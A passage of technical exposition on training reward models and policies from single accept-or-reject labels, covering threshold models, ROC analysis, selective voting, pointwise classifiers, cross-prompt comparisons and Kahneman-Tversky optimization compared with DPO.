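Yang and Ma built an estimation method on the same idea. It randomly splits each person's labels into pairs, discards the pairs with identical verdicts and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the rest. Each label appears in only one pair, which keeps the comparisons independent. Their guarantee holds even when people judge an average of only two items each, provided that enough people judge each item. They point out that a person who judges only one item contributes nothing to the estimate.

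Most chatbot users are in that position. The conclusion is severe because the method treats each threshold as completely unknown. If developers assume a distribution of thresholds, or that similar prompts have similar thresholds, single labels do carry information about the reward, but the accuracy of the estimates then depends on the accuracy of the assumption.

Estimating every person's threshold along with the scores is an unsafe alternative because it can exaggerate the gap between the scores. Suppose many people judge both responses in the example. For anyone who accepts exactly one, the best-fitting threshold is halfway between the two scores, so the model predicts that they accepted the better response with probability σ((r₁ − r₂) / 2). The actual rate among these people is 62%, and to match it the fitted gap has to be 1.0, twice the true gap. Adding more people does not correct this,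 because each person adds another unknown threshold.

### When the threshold does not cancel

If the person's threshold is t₁ for the first response and t₂ for the second, the same three steps give σ(r₁ − r₂ + t₂ − t₁). If the strict person labels the better response and the lenient person labels the worse one, then when exactly one response is accepted, it is the better one only 18% of the time, instead of 62%. One person's threshold can also change, for example when an excellent first answer raises their expectations for the second.

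A user who has already found a good response may reject the next one because they no longer need it. Their two labels would then depend partly on the order in which they saw the responses, which would violate Rasch's assumption that a person's earlier answers do not influence later ones.

The exact cancellation also depends on the logistic function. If acceptance followed a Gaussian curve and a person accepted exactly one of the two responses, the chance that they accepted the better one would be 69% at a threshold of 0 and 82% at a threshold of 3. Andrich describes the Rasch model as the only one of its family that allows the person's level to be removed explicitly, but Tutz (2023) shows in *Invariance of Comparisons* that some other models can also separate people from items.

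### Yes-or-no tasks and forced choices

Psychologists who study perception face the same problem. In a yes-or-no task, a faint light might appear in half of the trials, and after each trial the observer reports whether it was there. The answers depend on both the observer's sensitivity, which is how well they can detect the light, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before saying yes. The criterion corresponds to t. According to *Visual processing*, an observer who hesitates to say yes on weak evidence gets a lower proportion of answers right than one who is willing to guess.

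Suppose the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 without the light and on 1 with it. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion.

| Criterion | Says yes with the light | Says yes without it | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 69% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 62% |

The observer's eyesight is the same in all three rows. In a two-alternative forced choice, the light appears in one of two intervals, and the observer says which. They can pick the interval with the stronger evidence, so they need no criterion, and with the same eyesight they are right 76% of the time. This design largely removes the criterion, but an observer may still favour one interval, just as a reader may favour the response on the left.

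In the 1960s, the psychologist David Green proved a theorem that links the two tasks. Plotting the rate of correct yeses against the rate of false yeses for every possible criterion gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. As *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* explains, all points on one curve reflect the same accuracy and differ only in response bias. Green showed that the area under the curve equals the proportion of correct answers in a forced choice. The proof has three steps.

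1. Pick a random trial without the light, and use its evidence as the criterion. Criteria chosen in this way spread evenly along the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1.
2. The height of the curve at that criterion is the probability that a trial with the light produces stronger evidence.
3. The average height over all such criteria is the area under the curve. It is also the probability that a random trial with the light produces stronger evidence than a random trial without it, which is when the observer chooses correctly.

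In the example, the area is therefore 0.76. The theorem does not require bell curves, but the two intervals must provide independent evidence and the observer must not favor either one. *Forgetting in visual working memory* calls the area a criterion-free version of the probability of a correct response. Its experimenters traced the curve from ratings, treating each step on the scale as a separate criterion. A thumbs-up button has only one step, so it gives one point on the curve.

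Developers can calculate the same area for a reward model. It is the fraction of all pairs of an accepted and a rejected response in which the model scores the accepted one higher, with ties counting as half. Differences in users' thresholds still affect this area, because the thresholds helped determine which responses users accepted. Suppose half the prompts are casual chats, where users accept 80% of responses, and half are tax questions, where they accept 20%. A model that gives every chat response a 1 and every tax response a 0 has an area of 0.80, although its scores don't depend on the quality of the responses. Comparing accepted and rejected responses only within the same prompt would reduce its area to 0.50, the same as guessing.

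### Whether an answer is good enough

Because of the threshold, single labels also provide information that pairwise comparisons don't. Suppose everyone's threshold is 0, and we have two pairs of responses, one pair for each of two prompts.

| | Rewards | Chosen first in a comparison | Accepted when judged singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good answers | 3 and 2 | 73% and 27% | 95% and 88% |
| Two bad answers | −3 and −4 | 73% and 27% | 5% and 2% |

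The comparisons look the same for both prompts, but the single labels show that neither answer to the second prompt is acceptable. A developer could use these labels to decide when a chatbot should ask for clarification, or to find subjects where it needs better training data. However, the labels only show whether a response meets the standards of the people who gave them. If users expect more next year, they will accept fewer of the same responses.

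In some tasks, the facts determine whether a response is acceptable. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, suggest that yes-or-no feedback may suit mathematical proofs because each step is either correct or incorrect. Competent judges then have little room to apply different thresholds, so it is usually clear whether an acceptance reflects a good response or a lenient judge.

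Single labels are less efficient than direct comparisons for ranking responses, even when every threshold is known. If two responses are both close to the threshold, estimating the gap between them to a given margin of error takes about four times as many labels as comparisons. This requires about twice as much reading, since each label involves one response and each comparison involves two. The disadvantage is modest if users provide the labels for free.

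### Who clicks and what silence means

So far every reader has given a verdict, but real users choose whether to give one. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with a response, and 1% of those satisfied users press thumbs-up. Of the dissatisfied 20%, 6% press thumbs-down. Then 0.8% of all users press thumbs-up and 1.2% press thumbs-down, so 60% of the votes are negative even though most users liked the response.

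The threshold model shows exactly what this selection does. If satisfied users vote with probability u and dissatisfied users with probability v, the log-odds that a vote is positive are

r − t + log(u / v)

Selective voting therefore has the same effect as changing the threshold. In the example, log(u / v) is −1.79, which makes the voters look much stricter than the users as a whole. This extra term would cancel between two responses to the same prompt if u and v depend only on the prompt, but not if they also depend on the response. Satisfied users may be more likely to vote on a witty answer than on an equally useful plain one, and the votes would then overstate the witty answer's reward.

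A missing vote is harder to interpret, since both satisfied and dissatisfied users usually leave without voting. Statisticians call data positive-unlabelled when some records are known positives and the rest could be either positive or negative. The hearts on Meta's chatbot are an example. In the following invented figures, only satisfied users press the heart.

| | Companionship chat | Tax question |
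|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 60% | 90% |
| Satisfied users who press the heart | 2% | 0.2% |
| All users who press the heart | 1.2% | 0.18% |
| Silent users who are satisfied | 60% | 90% |

If a developer treated silence as rejection, the tax answer would seem less than a sixth as likely to please as the other response, although it satisfied more people. Nine out of ten of its "rejections" would come from satisfied users. If satisfied users were equally likely to click on every response, the number of hearts would be proportional to the number of satisfied users, so the order would be right. The developer still couldn't tell how many users were satisfied. If 1.2% of users clicked the heart, it could be that 60% were satisfied and 2% of those clicked, or that 12% were satisfied and 10% of those clicked.

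Economists have a similar problem when they know a product's sales but not how many shoppers considered it and bought nothing. *Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares* (Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey of 29 papers in leading journals, of which 24 relied on ad hoc assumptions about this number and only five tested how much the assumptions mattered. In the simplest model, the difference in utility between two products in the same market is the logarithm of the ratio of their sales, so it does not depend on the missing number. But the number is needed to work out each product's utility relative to buying nothing, much as the click rate is needed to work out how many users were satisfied.

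Bugni and colleagues use a range of possible values for the missing number and calculate the corresponding range of answers. A developer could do the same with silent users. If 1% of all users press the heart, and between 2% and 10% of satisfied users press it, then between 10% and 50% of users are satisfied. Asking a random sample of users for a verdict would narrow this range, as long as most of them answered. Some training methods instead reweight the prompts, but reweighting observed votes cannot show what silent users thought without further assumptions.

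### Whether ratings and choices agree

The threshold model assumes that the same reward underlies a verdict on one response and a choice between two. Bansal and colleagues tested how well the two formats agree. They had 26 crowd workers judge 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Half rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7, while the others saw both responses and chose one or declared a tie. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgments of three. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences by checking which response scored higher.

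| Ratings compared with choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format but not the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Two unrelated sets of results with the same outcome frequencies would match about 33% of the time. The agreement is therefore weak, but most of the mismatches involve ties. When neither format produced a tie, the preferred response was the same 66% of the time.

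Noise alone could explain a figure that low. If workers independently favoured the better response 78% of the time in each format, the two formats would agree 66% of the time, even if the underlying rewards were identical. Bansal and colleagues found that the responses in inconsistent pairs were closer in quality, which fits this explanation. Different workers gave the ratings and the choices, so differences between people may also account for some of the disagreement.

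The format itself may also matter. In one example, workers who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. In another test, people saw both responses together but rated each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these ratings still differed from those implied by the separate ratings in 58% of pairs.

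Ties can also reflect the rater's standard. The human raters in this study gave many responses a perfect 7, and a rater who gives two excellent responses a 7 can't show which is better. *New improved gamma* describes the same effect in confidence ratings, where very generous or very cautious raters put most items in the same category and so produce more ties. Accept-or-reject labels have only two categories, so ties are even more common. In the earlier example, the strict person gave both responses the same label 56% of the time, and the lenient person did so 65% of the time.

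The feedback format also affected training. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on either ratings or choices from GPT-3.5, then used each model to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared these picks with responses from an older OpenAI model, the ratings-trained model's picks won 39% of the time and the choice-trained model's won 45%, compared with 34% for unselected responses. When people instead rated each response separately, both models' picks scored only about 4 or 5 points higher than unselected responses, with the ratings-trained model slightly ahead. A developer's conclusion about which training data was better could therefore depend on the test format.

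The formats agree much better when researchers combine many judgments into a scale. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores for a set of texts and Bradley-Terry scores fitted to people's pairwise choices. Andrich cites a 1978 study in which paired comparisons and separate yes-or-no answers gave equivalent scales, after adjustment for their arbitrary zero points and units. These results support the idea of a shared underlying score. But ordering a whole collection of texts is easier than choosing between two similar responses from the same model, which preference training often requires.

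Language models that act as judges also give direct scores that conflict with their pairwise choices. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests them on 650 questions with six answers each and finds that such conflicts are widespread, especially on the harder questions. Human annotators in the same study often contradicted themselves too.

It is also unclear which format is more reliable. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), which concerns search results, cites research showing that people agree with each other more when they compare two documents than when they grade them separately. The threshold model predicts this, since strict and lenient graders can still choose the same document. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* finds that model judges are easier to mislead when they compare responses. When the researchers gave the weaker responses superficial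 features that the judges liked, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for separate scores. Seeing two responses together removes the need for a threshold, but it can also draw attention to differences unrelated to quality.

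## Training a reward model as an accept-or-reject classifier

The most direct way to learn from single labels is to train a network to predict them. Developers can use the same network as for pairs, but each training example contains only one response.

### From one response to one score

Researchers call this pointwise training. Each example takes three steps.

1. The network processes the prompt and the response, and outputs a score, s.
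2. The logistic function turns the score into σ(s), the predicted probability of acceptance.
3. The loss is the binary cross-entropy, −log σ(s) if the person accepted the response and −log(1 − σ(s)) if they rejected it.

Han and colleagues trained their classifier for heart emojis this way, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label for whether the user had added a heart.

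Suppose people accept a particular response to a particular prompt with probability p. The average loss is −p log σ(s) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(s)), and its slope is σ(s) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which is at σ(s) = p, or

s = log(p / (1 − p))

The best score is therefore the log-odds of acceptance. Under the threshold model, p = σ(r(x, y) − t), so the score estimates r(x, y) − t. If everyone who sends a given prompt has the same threshold, the difference between two responses' scores is their true reward gap. A perfectly fitted classifier would then rank responses as well as a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model.

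Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has an absolute level. A score above zero predicts that most people will accept the response, whatever the prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* points out that absolute scores let developers filter training data with a fixed cut-off. The scores from its best Bradley-Terry model, which ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark, have no such fixed meaning.

### Correcting for extra accept labels

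About 0.1% of messages had responses with hearts, but Han and colleagues raised their share to 10% of the training data. Such upsampling raises every predicted probability, but developers can calculate by how much from the fraction a of accepted records and the fraction b of rejected records that they keep.

1. For a response with acceptance probability p, the accepts and rejects that remain are in the ratio a × p to b × (1 − p).
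2. The odds of acceptance in the training data are therefore (a / b) × p / (1 − p).
3. Taking logarithms, the fitted score is log(p / (1 − p)) + log(a / b).

In the hearts example, the overall odds of a heart rose from 1/999 to 1/9, so a / b is 111 and every score is ln(111) = 4.71 too high. A prediction of 50% therefore corresponds to a real heart rate of 0.9%. Subtracting 4.71 from each score corrects the predictions.

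The correction doesn't change the ranking or the gaps between scores, but it matters if a developer uses the predicted probability as the reward. Two responses with real heart rates of 0.1% and 0.2% differ by a tenth of a percentage point, while their uncorrected predictions, 10% and 18%, differ by eight points. Without the correction, upsampling would make the reward much stronger relative to the KL penalty.

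The shift is the same for every response only if a and b are the same for every prompt. If a developer balances accepts and rejects separately within each type of prompt, each type gets its own shift, which changes the prompt term.

### When the prompt predicts the label

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 responses to writing prompts, of which users accepted 90%, and 1,000 responses to coding prompts, of which they accepted 40%. A model that uses only the type of prompt gives every writing response a score of 2.20 and every coding response a score of −0.41. It predicts that users will accept all the writing responses and reject all the coding responses, so it is right about 900 writing responses and 600 coding responses, or 75% overall. But it cannot rank two answers to the same prompt, because it gives them the same score.

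Its other results would also look respectable. Its loss is 0.50, compared with 0.65 for a model that always predicts the overall acceptance rate, and the area under its ROC curve is 0.77. Han and colleagues report an area of 0.85 for their heart classifier on new conversations. We can't tell from that figure alone how much the classifier learned about responses and how much it learned about the conversations in which people give hearts.

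Accuracy on same-prompt pairs does reveal the difference, and the model in the example would get only 50%. Developers therefore need some paired data for testing even if they train only on single labels.

The correct score, r(x, y) − t, includes the prompt term, so learning that term is not a mistake. The problem arises when a model attributes the prompt's effect to some feature of the response. Suppose the acceptance rates above break down as follows.

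| | Responses with code | Responses without code |
|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts | 360 of 800 accepted (45%) | 40 of 200 accepted (20%) |
| Writing prompts | None | 900 of 1,000 accepted (90%) |
| All prompts | 360 of 800 accepted (45%) | 940 of 1,200 accepted (78%) |

A classifier that detects code but not the type of prompt would learn that code makes acceptance less likely. Given two answers to a coding prompt, it would choose the one without code, even though users accept such answers less than half as often as answers with code, so it would do worse than guessing on these pairs. Training on same-prompt pairs avoids this error because both responses answer the same type of prompt. A classifier that detects both code and prompt type also avoids it, so the risk depends on which features the network has learned.

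Differences between raters cause similar trouble. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), crowd workers rated single responses from 1 to 5. A model that predicted these ratings from the text and the workers' mouse and eye movements explained only about 5% of the variation. The researchers suggest that each worker may have tended to score high or low, and noticed that workers rarely changed their score within a session.

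### When differences work better than direct scores

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for numerical rewards. It assumes that the observed reward is f(x, y) + b(x) plus noise. The model can represent f, which depends on the response, but may not be able to represent b, which depends only on the prompt. One method fits the rewards directly by minimizing squared error. The other fits the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so b cancels.

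If the model cannot represent b, the error guarantee for the direct method, unlike the one for the difference method, includes a term that does not shrink with more data. But subtraction discards information. If nearly all the responses to a given prompt are alike in the respect that matters, little can be learned about it from differences within prompts, while a lot may be learned from comparing rewards across prompts.

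A simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses to each illustrates both effects. When b was zero, the direct method chose better responses than the difference method in every run where the data included any responses of the less common kind. When those responses made up 2% of the data, the difference method did better once b was large enough.

Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on answers from a small Llama model, using scores from three existing reward models as the observed rewards. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, the difference method was clearly better for all three reward models. At 512 responses per prompt, the reward lost by not choosing the best response was 10% to 24% lower with the difference method.

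Human feedback rarely includes 64 responses to one prompt, and single-label data has only one response per prompt. The study's researchers also used squared error and leave open whether the same trade-off arises with the logistic losses used for preferences.

### Splitting pairs into wins and losses

Sun and colleagues instead start with pairs and arrive at a classifier. Scoring better responses higher (order consistency) is enough to pick the best one, so they let the scores be any increasing function of the true rewards.

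Nobody can observe the true rewards, so the reward model is trained to agree with annotators instead. If the annotators are usually right, a model that almost always agrees with them will provably order most pairs correctly. This guarantee requires annotators to be right more than 90% of the time on all but a small share of pairs. Real labels probably fall short of that, given how often InstructGPT's contractors disagreed.

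One alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss splits each pair of responses into two records. The preferred response gets the label 1, the rejected response gets 0, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the labels. If it classifies both responses correctly, it also orders them correctly, so its rate of ordering errors can't exceed the sum of its error rates on preferred and rejected responses. The classifier's log-odds for the label 1 then serve as the reward. Developers can use any standard classifier, including decision trees, because the method never subtracts one score from another during training.

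This score estimates the log-odds of beating a typical opponent, so it depends on which opponents are in the data. The table gives the winning probability and the resulting score for two responses.

| Response's reward | Every opponent has reward 0 | Half have reward 0, half have reward 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% (score 1.00) | 39% (score −0.45) |
| 2 | 88% (score 2.00) | 50% (score 0.00) |

Stronger opponents lower the two responses' scores, and the mixture of opponents shrinks the gap between those scores from 1.00 to 0.45. The scores still rank the responses correctly because both are compared with the same opponents.

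When both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, the typical opponent's reward takes the place of the acceptance threshold. A response with a reward of 2 whose rivals have a reward of 3 wins 27% of the time. On another prompt, a response with a reward of 1 whose rivals have a reward of 0 wins 73% of the time. The classifier would score the second response higher, although its reward is lower. However, each pair adds one win and one loss for its prompt, so the prompt alone can't predict the label, and the problem in the writing-and-coding example does not arise.

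### More than 12,000 simulated runs

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. Six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters wrote responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. As in their cross-prompt test, another reward model simulated the annotator, and each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses. The simulated annotator made more errors when two responses had similar scores. The trained reward models were small and used fixed embeddings of the text.

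The classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry models, although the Bradley-Terry models were better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers also lost less performance as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%. At a fixed level of annotator skill, they picked better responses with 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

Human preference labels probably contain more than 10% errors, so these results favour the classifiers. But the simulated annotator had one consistent set of preferences, and the researchers used the same default settings throughout instead of tuning each method. Training the whole language model, as developers usually do, could also change the result. The labels were wins and losses, so the runs do not show how well a classifier works when users' thresholds vary.

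### Comparing answers to different prompts

If opponents came from all prompts, every response would be judged against the same pool, and scores would be comparable across prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts can also make labels more accurate, because large reward gaps are easier to judge and two responses that one model writes to the same prompt are often similar in quality. They prove that random pairs from different prompts are easier to label correctly on average if the rewards for every prompt have distributions of the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, with different centres and spreads.

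In their simulations, cross-prompt comparisons helped most when the two answers to a prompt were similar. Randomly chosen pairs of answers to the same prompt had reward gaps about as small as those similar pairs, so cross-prompt comparisons might also help with ordinary preference datasets.

The proof assumes that people find it no harder to compare answers to different prompts than answers to the same prompt. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* by asking people which of two responses better answered its own prompt. The table shows how often the annotators agreed.

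| | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 69% | 62% |
| Helpful dialogue | 70.1% | 68.8% |

Agreement fell slightly for dialogue and more for summaries, although larger reward gaps alone should have raised it. The workers in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* also compared each response with the one they had seen for the previous question. They preferred the current response 70% of the time, which the researchers describe as a strong bias. People can compare responses across prompts, but they make errors that Sun and colleagues' simulated annotator did not.

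Cross-prompt pairs also break the cancellation in DPO, because β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) remains in the loss when the prompts x₁ and x₂ differ. Bansal and colleagues instead use the probability that the model gives to the prompt and response together. This probability has one normalizing constant for all prompts, so the constant cancels. The prompt term becomes part of the prompt's own probability, because under the best joint model, β times the log of the ratio of a prompt's new probability to its reference probability equals β log Z(x) minus a constant. On summaries, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way had a win rate 5.2 points higher than one trained with DPO, and on dialogue it was 3.3 points higher.

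### Meta's test with one response per prompt

Han and colleagues ran a controlled test of how much a reward model loses without pairs. They took the pairs in Anthropic's Helpful dataset, randomly kept one response from each and labelled it 1 if it had won or 0 if it had lost. They then trained reward models in three ways:

1. on the full pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss
2. on the full pairs, with binary cross-entropy on each response separately
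3. on the single responses, with binary cross-entropy

The second set-up keeps both responses but drops the comparison from the loss, which helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the missing responses. The researchers tested each model on new pairs of responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model was the most accurate, and the model trained on single responses was about 3% less accurate. The gap shrank as the training data grew and became marginal above 100,000 samples.

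This is good evidence that a classifier can learn to rank responses without seeing two answers to the same prompt. However, the labels were derived from comparisons, so they contain no real acceptance threshold. A 0 means only that the response lost its comparison, even if both responses were excellent. Because the researchers chose which response to keep at random, every prompt had an equal chance of a 1 or a 0, and a model given only the prompt would have been right half the time. The test therefore removed the main difficulty of user feedback, which is that some kinds of prompt get far more accepts than others.

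A written standard can help annotators apply a more consistent threshold. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a set-up that labels a response "yes" for helpfulness if all three annotators rated it mostly or perfectly helpful, and "no" if they rated it slightly helpful or not helpful.

### Other comparisons on matched data

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, compare pointwise cross-entropy with a pairwise loss for training models that judge each step of a mathematical solution. They trained the same model on identical correct and incorrect steps, once with each loss. The original model accepted 69.3% of incorrect steps. Pointwise training reduced this to 67.3%, and pairwise training reduced it to 61.8%.

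Their explanation separates the average of two scores from the gap between them. The pairwise loss depends only on the gap, while cross-entropy also pushes the average towards a particular level. Suppose a model gives a correct step a probability of 0.85 and an incorrect one 0.80. The model already ranks the steps correctly, but cross-entropy still pushes the 0.80 strongly towards zero. This could suppress sound reasoning that the two steps share.

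However, a pairwise loss does not fix the average score. If all the scores fell, the model would accept fewer incorrect steps at a fixed cut-off without getting better at distinguishing them from correct ones. Ranking accuracy is a fairer test. In a simulation that measured it, Agrawal and colleagues found that the pairwise model was more accurate when two steps had similar scores.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares pairwise choices with ratings. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and recorded how much better it was. The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench.

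| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicting helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry loss multiplied by the strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then the multiplied Bradley-Terry loss | 93.7% |

The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. The two formats also contain different information, which may explain why training on both worked best. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

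These ratings gave much more information than a thumbs-up, because they had five levels and the training data combined the judgments of several annotators who followed guidelines. The annotators also saw both responses, so they probably applied much the same standard to each. The near-tie between ratings and choices is therefore weak evidence about single labels from users who each see one response and judge it by their own standard.

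## Kahneman-Tversky optimization

DPO needs a second response to cancel β log Z(x). Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains the policy on single labels and instead compares each response with a baseline. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles.

### From gambles to responses

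In prospect theory, people judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z0. Its value to them is

(z − z0)^α for a gain

−λ × (z0 − z)^α for a loss

In experiments with money, the median person had an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25. An α below 1 means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A λ above 1 means that losses matter more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. With z0 at zero, winning $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a value of −129.5. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 pays $60 on average, but under this function it is worth only as much as a guaranteed $30.

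KTO makes four changes to the function.

1. The outcome is the log ratio, log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), instead of an amount of money.
2. The logistic function replaces the power function, whose exponent made training numerically unstable. It also flattens for large gains and large losses.
3. The number β controls how quickly the curve flattens. Multiplying the log ratio by β gives the implicit reward, as in DPO.
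4. Two weights replace λ. Accepted (desirable) responses get λ_D and rejected (undesirable) ones get λ_U. An accepted response keeps the weight λ_D even when its log ratio is below the reference point.

The value of a response is then

λ_D × σ(β × (log ratio − z0)) if the person accepted it

λ_U × σ(β × (z0 − log ratio)) if the person rejected it

The loss for each record is its weight minus its value. Training therefore raises the log ratios of accepted responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

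Prospect theory also describes how people misjudge probabilities. KTO leaves this part out because users never see the full range of responses a model might give.

### What the baseline would cancel

Ethayarajh and colleagues define KTO's baseline, z0, as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy on the prompt, which is the average log ratio of the policy's own responses. They assume that people judge a response against everything else the model could have written.

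An exact baseline of this kind would remove the prompt term. Suppose the policy is the best one for some reward r.

1. The implicit reward of each response is r(x, y) − β log Z(x).
2. Averaging this over the policy's own responses gives β × z0, which equals their average reward minus β log Z(x).
3. Subtracting the second expression from the first cancels β log Z(x). It leaves r(x, y) minus the average reward of the policy's responses to x.

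KTO thus compares a response with the average of all the policy's responses, whereas DPO compares it with a second response. This has the form of the threshold model, with the acceptance threshold t equal to the average reward. KTO in effect assumes that people are equally likely to accept or reject a response that is as good as the policy's average for that prompt.

In the earlier example with β at 1, the good response had an implicit reward of 0 for the easy prompt and 1.51 for the hard prompt. Subtracting the exact baselines of 0 and 0.41 leaves 0 and 1.10, the amounts by which each response's implicit reward exceeds the policy's average for that prompt.

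### Estimating the baseline from mismatched pairs

Sampling new responses from the policy throughout training would be slow, so KTO estimates z0 from the records it is already processing.

1. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response.
2. It calculates the log ratio of each mismatched pair and takes the average.
3. If the average is negative, it uses zero instead.

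If the mismatched log ratios are 3, −2, 6 and 1, their average is 2, so z0 is 2 for all four records. If they are 1, −6, 2 and −1, the average is −1 and z0 is set to 0. A real divergence is never negative, but the average of a few samples can be. Replacing negative averages with zero biases the estimate upwards but makes it vary less.

Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correctly matched responses because people often chose them as clear examples of good or bad answers, so their log ratios tend to be extreme. But the policy would not normally answer a question about wine with an answer about tax, so the mismatched average only roughly approximates the divergence. The researchers accept this bias and compare it to how people judge what is normal from examples they have seen recently.

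Sharing one estimate across the batch reduces noise, since a single mismatched pair provides little information, but it loses the exact cancellation. In the example above, the easy and hard prompts would share a baseline of about 0.20 instead of having baselines of 0 and 0.41. Richemond and colleagues criticize KTO for this sharing.

Training treats z0 as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. Otherwise, the policy could reduce the loss on an accepted response just by making the mismatched responses in the batch less likely. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that training therefore does not explicitly minimize KTO's stated loss and could, in principle, fail to converge as a result.

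Developers can sometimes set z0 to zero and save the computation needed to estimate it. If they first fine-tune the model on the same accepted responses and use the result as the reference policy, the estimate soon approaches zero anyway.

### Pushes that fade in both directions

The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), so the gradient of the loss with respect to an accepted response's log probability has magnitude λ_D × β × σ(1 − σ). Using DPO's loss, −log σ, would replace the factor σ(1 − σ) with 1 − σ. The table compares the two factors for an accepted response when β is 0.1 and z0 is 5.

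| Log ratio | Value (λ_D = 1) | KTO factor, σ(1 − σ) | Factor with −log σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −35 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Both losses have almost no gradient for the response in the first row, which training has already made more likely. They differ most in the last row, where someone accepted a response that training has made less likely. The gradient of −log σ is largest for this response, while KTO's is close to zero. A log ratio of −35 is not unusual for long text. Over 200 tokens, it means that each token is on average about 16% less likely than under the reference policy.

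If the label in the last row is a mistake, KTO correctly ignores it. *SeaPO* (2025) provides some support for ignoring such labels. When both responses in a pair could be correct, training on such pairs made DPO's results slightly unstable but modestly improved KTO's. KTO lacks this protection at the start of training, when every log ratio is zero and every record therefore gets the same factor of 0.25. It can discount a mislabelled response only after other records have moved that response's probability against its label.

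The drawback is that KTO also learns little from correct labels on difficult responses. Training may barely raise the probability of an accepted answer that uses an unfamiliar but better method, or barely lower that of a rejected harmful response that the policy has come to favour strongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using a lower β and training for longer. With β at 0.01, the factor in the last row rises to 0.24, almost as high as for a log ratio of 20. Binary classifier optimization, a later method, keeps the −log σ loss.

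### Why disagreement leads to majority rule

Suppose people accept a response with probability q, and let u = β × (log ratio − z0). The average loss is

λ_D × q × (1 − σ(u)) + λ_U × (1 − q) × σ(u)

This is linear in σ(u), so it has no minimum between the two ends. With equal weights, KTO keeps raising the probability of a response that more than half of people accept and keeps lowering the probability of one that more than half reject. The gradients shrink, but they never cancel at a finite log ratio. Binary cross-entropy, by contrast, has its minimum at the log-odds of acceptance.

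The labels and weights determine whether KTO raises or lowers a response's probability, and the baseline affects only how strongly it does so. This matters when acceptance rates differ between prompts. In the earlier example, people accepted 45% of responses with code to coding prompts and 20% of those without. With equal weights, KTO lowers the probability of both. At the same log ratio, it pushes responses without code down six times as hard, so at first those with code still gain relative to them. But as with DPO, the probability taken from both may go to responses that nobody has judged.

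The paper's Theorem 4.3 applies this reasoning to pairs. It assumes that a prompt has two responses, that a share p of people (more than half) prefer A and the rest prefer B, and that KTO receives each choice as one accepted and one rejected response. If λ_D equals λ_U, KTO's best policy always gives A. DPO's best policy gives B more often if

p^(1/β) × π_ref(A | x) < (1 − p)^(1/β) × π_ref(B | x)

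DPO's pull towards the reference policy causes this, as in the earlier example with a 75% majority. With a 60% majority and β at 0.1, it happens if the reference policy produces B more than about 58 times as often as A.

Ethayarajh and colleagues take this as evidence that KTO has a better worst case when preferences are inconsistent. But the theorem involves only two responses, which can't form a preference cycle, so it covers only disagreement between people. KTO also handles that disagreement in an extreme way, because a 51% majority gets its preferred response every time. In DPO, the pull towards the reference policy disappears only when people are unanimous, whereas in KTO any majority removes it. The paper acknowledges that majority rule conflicts with many theories of fairness.

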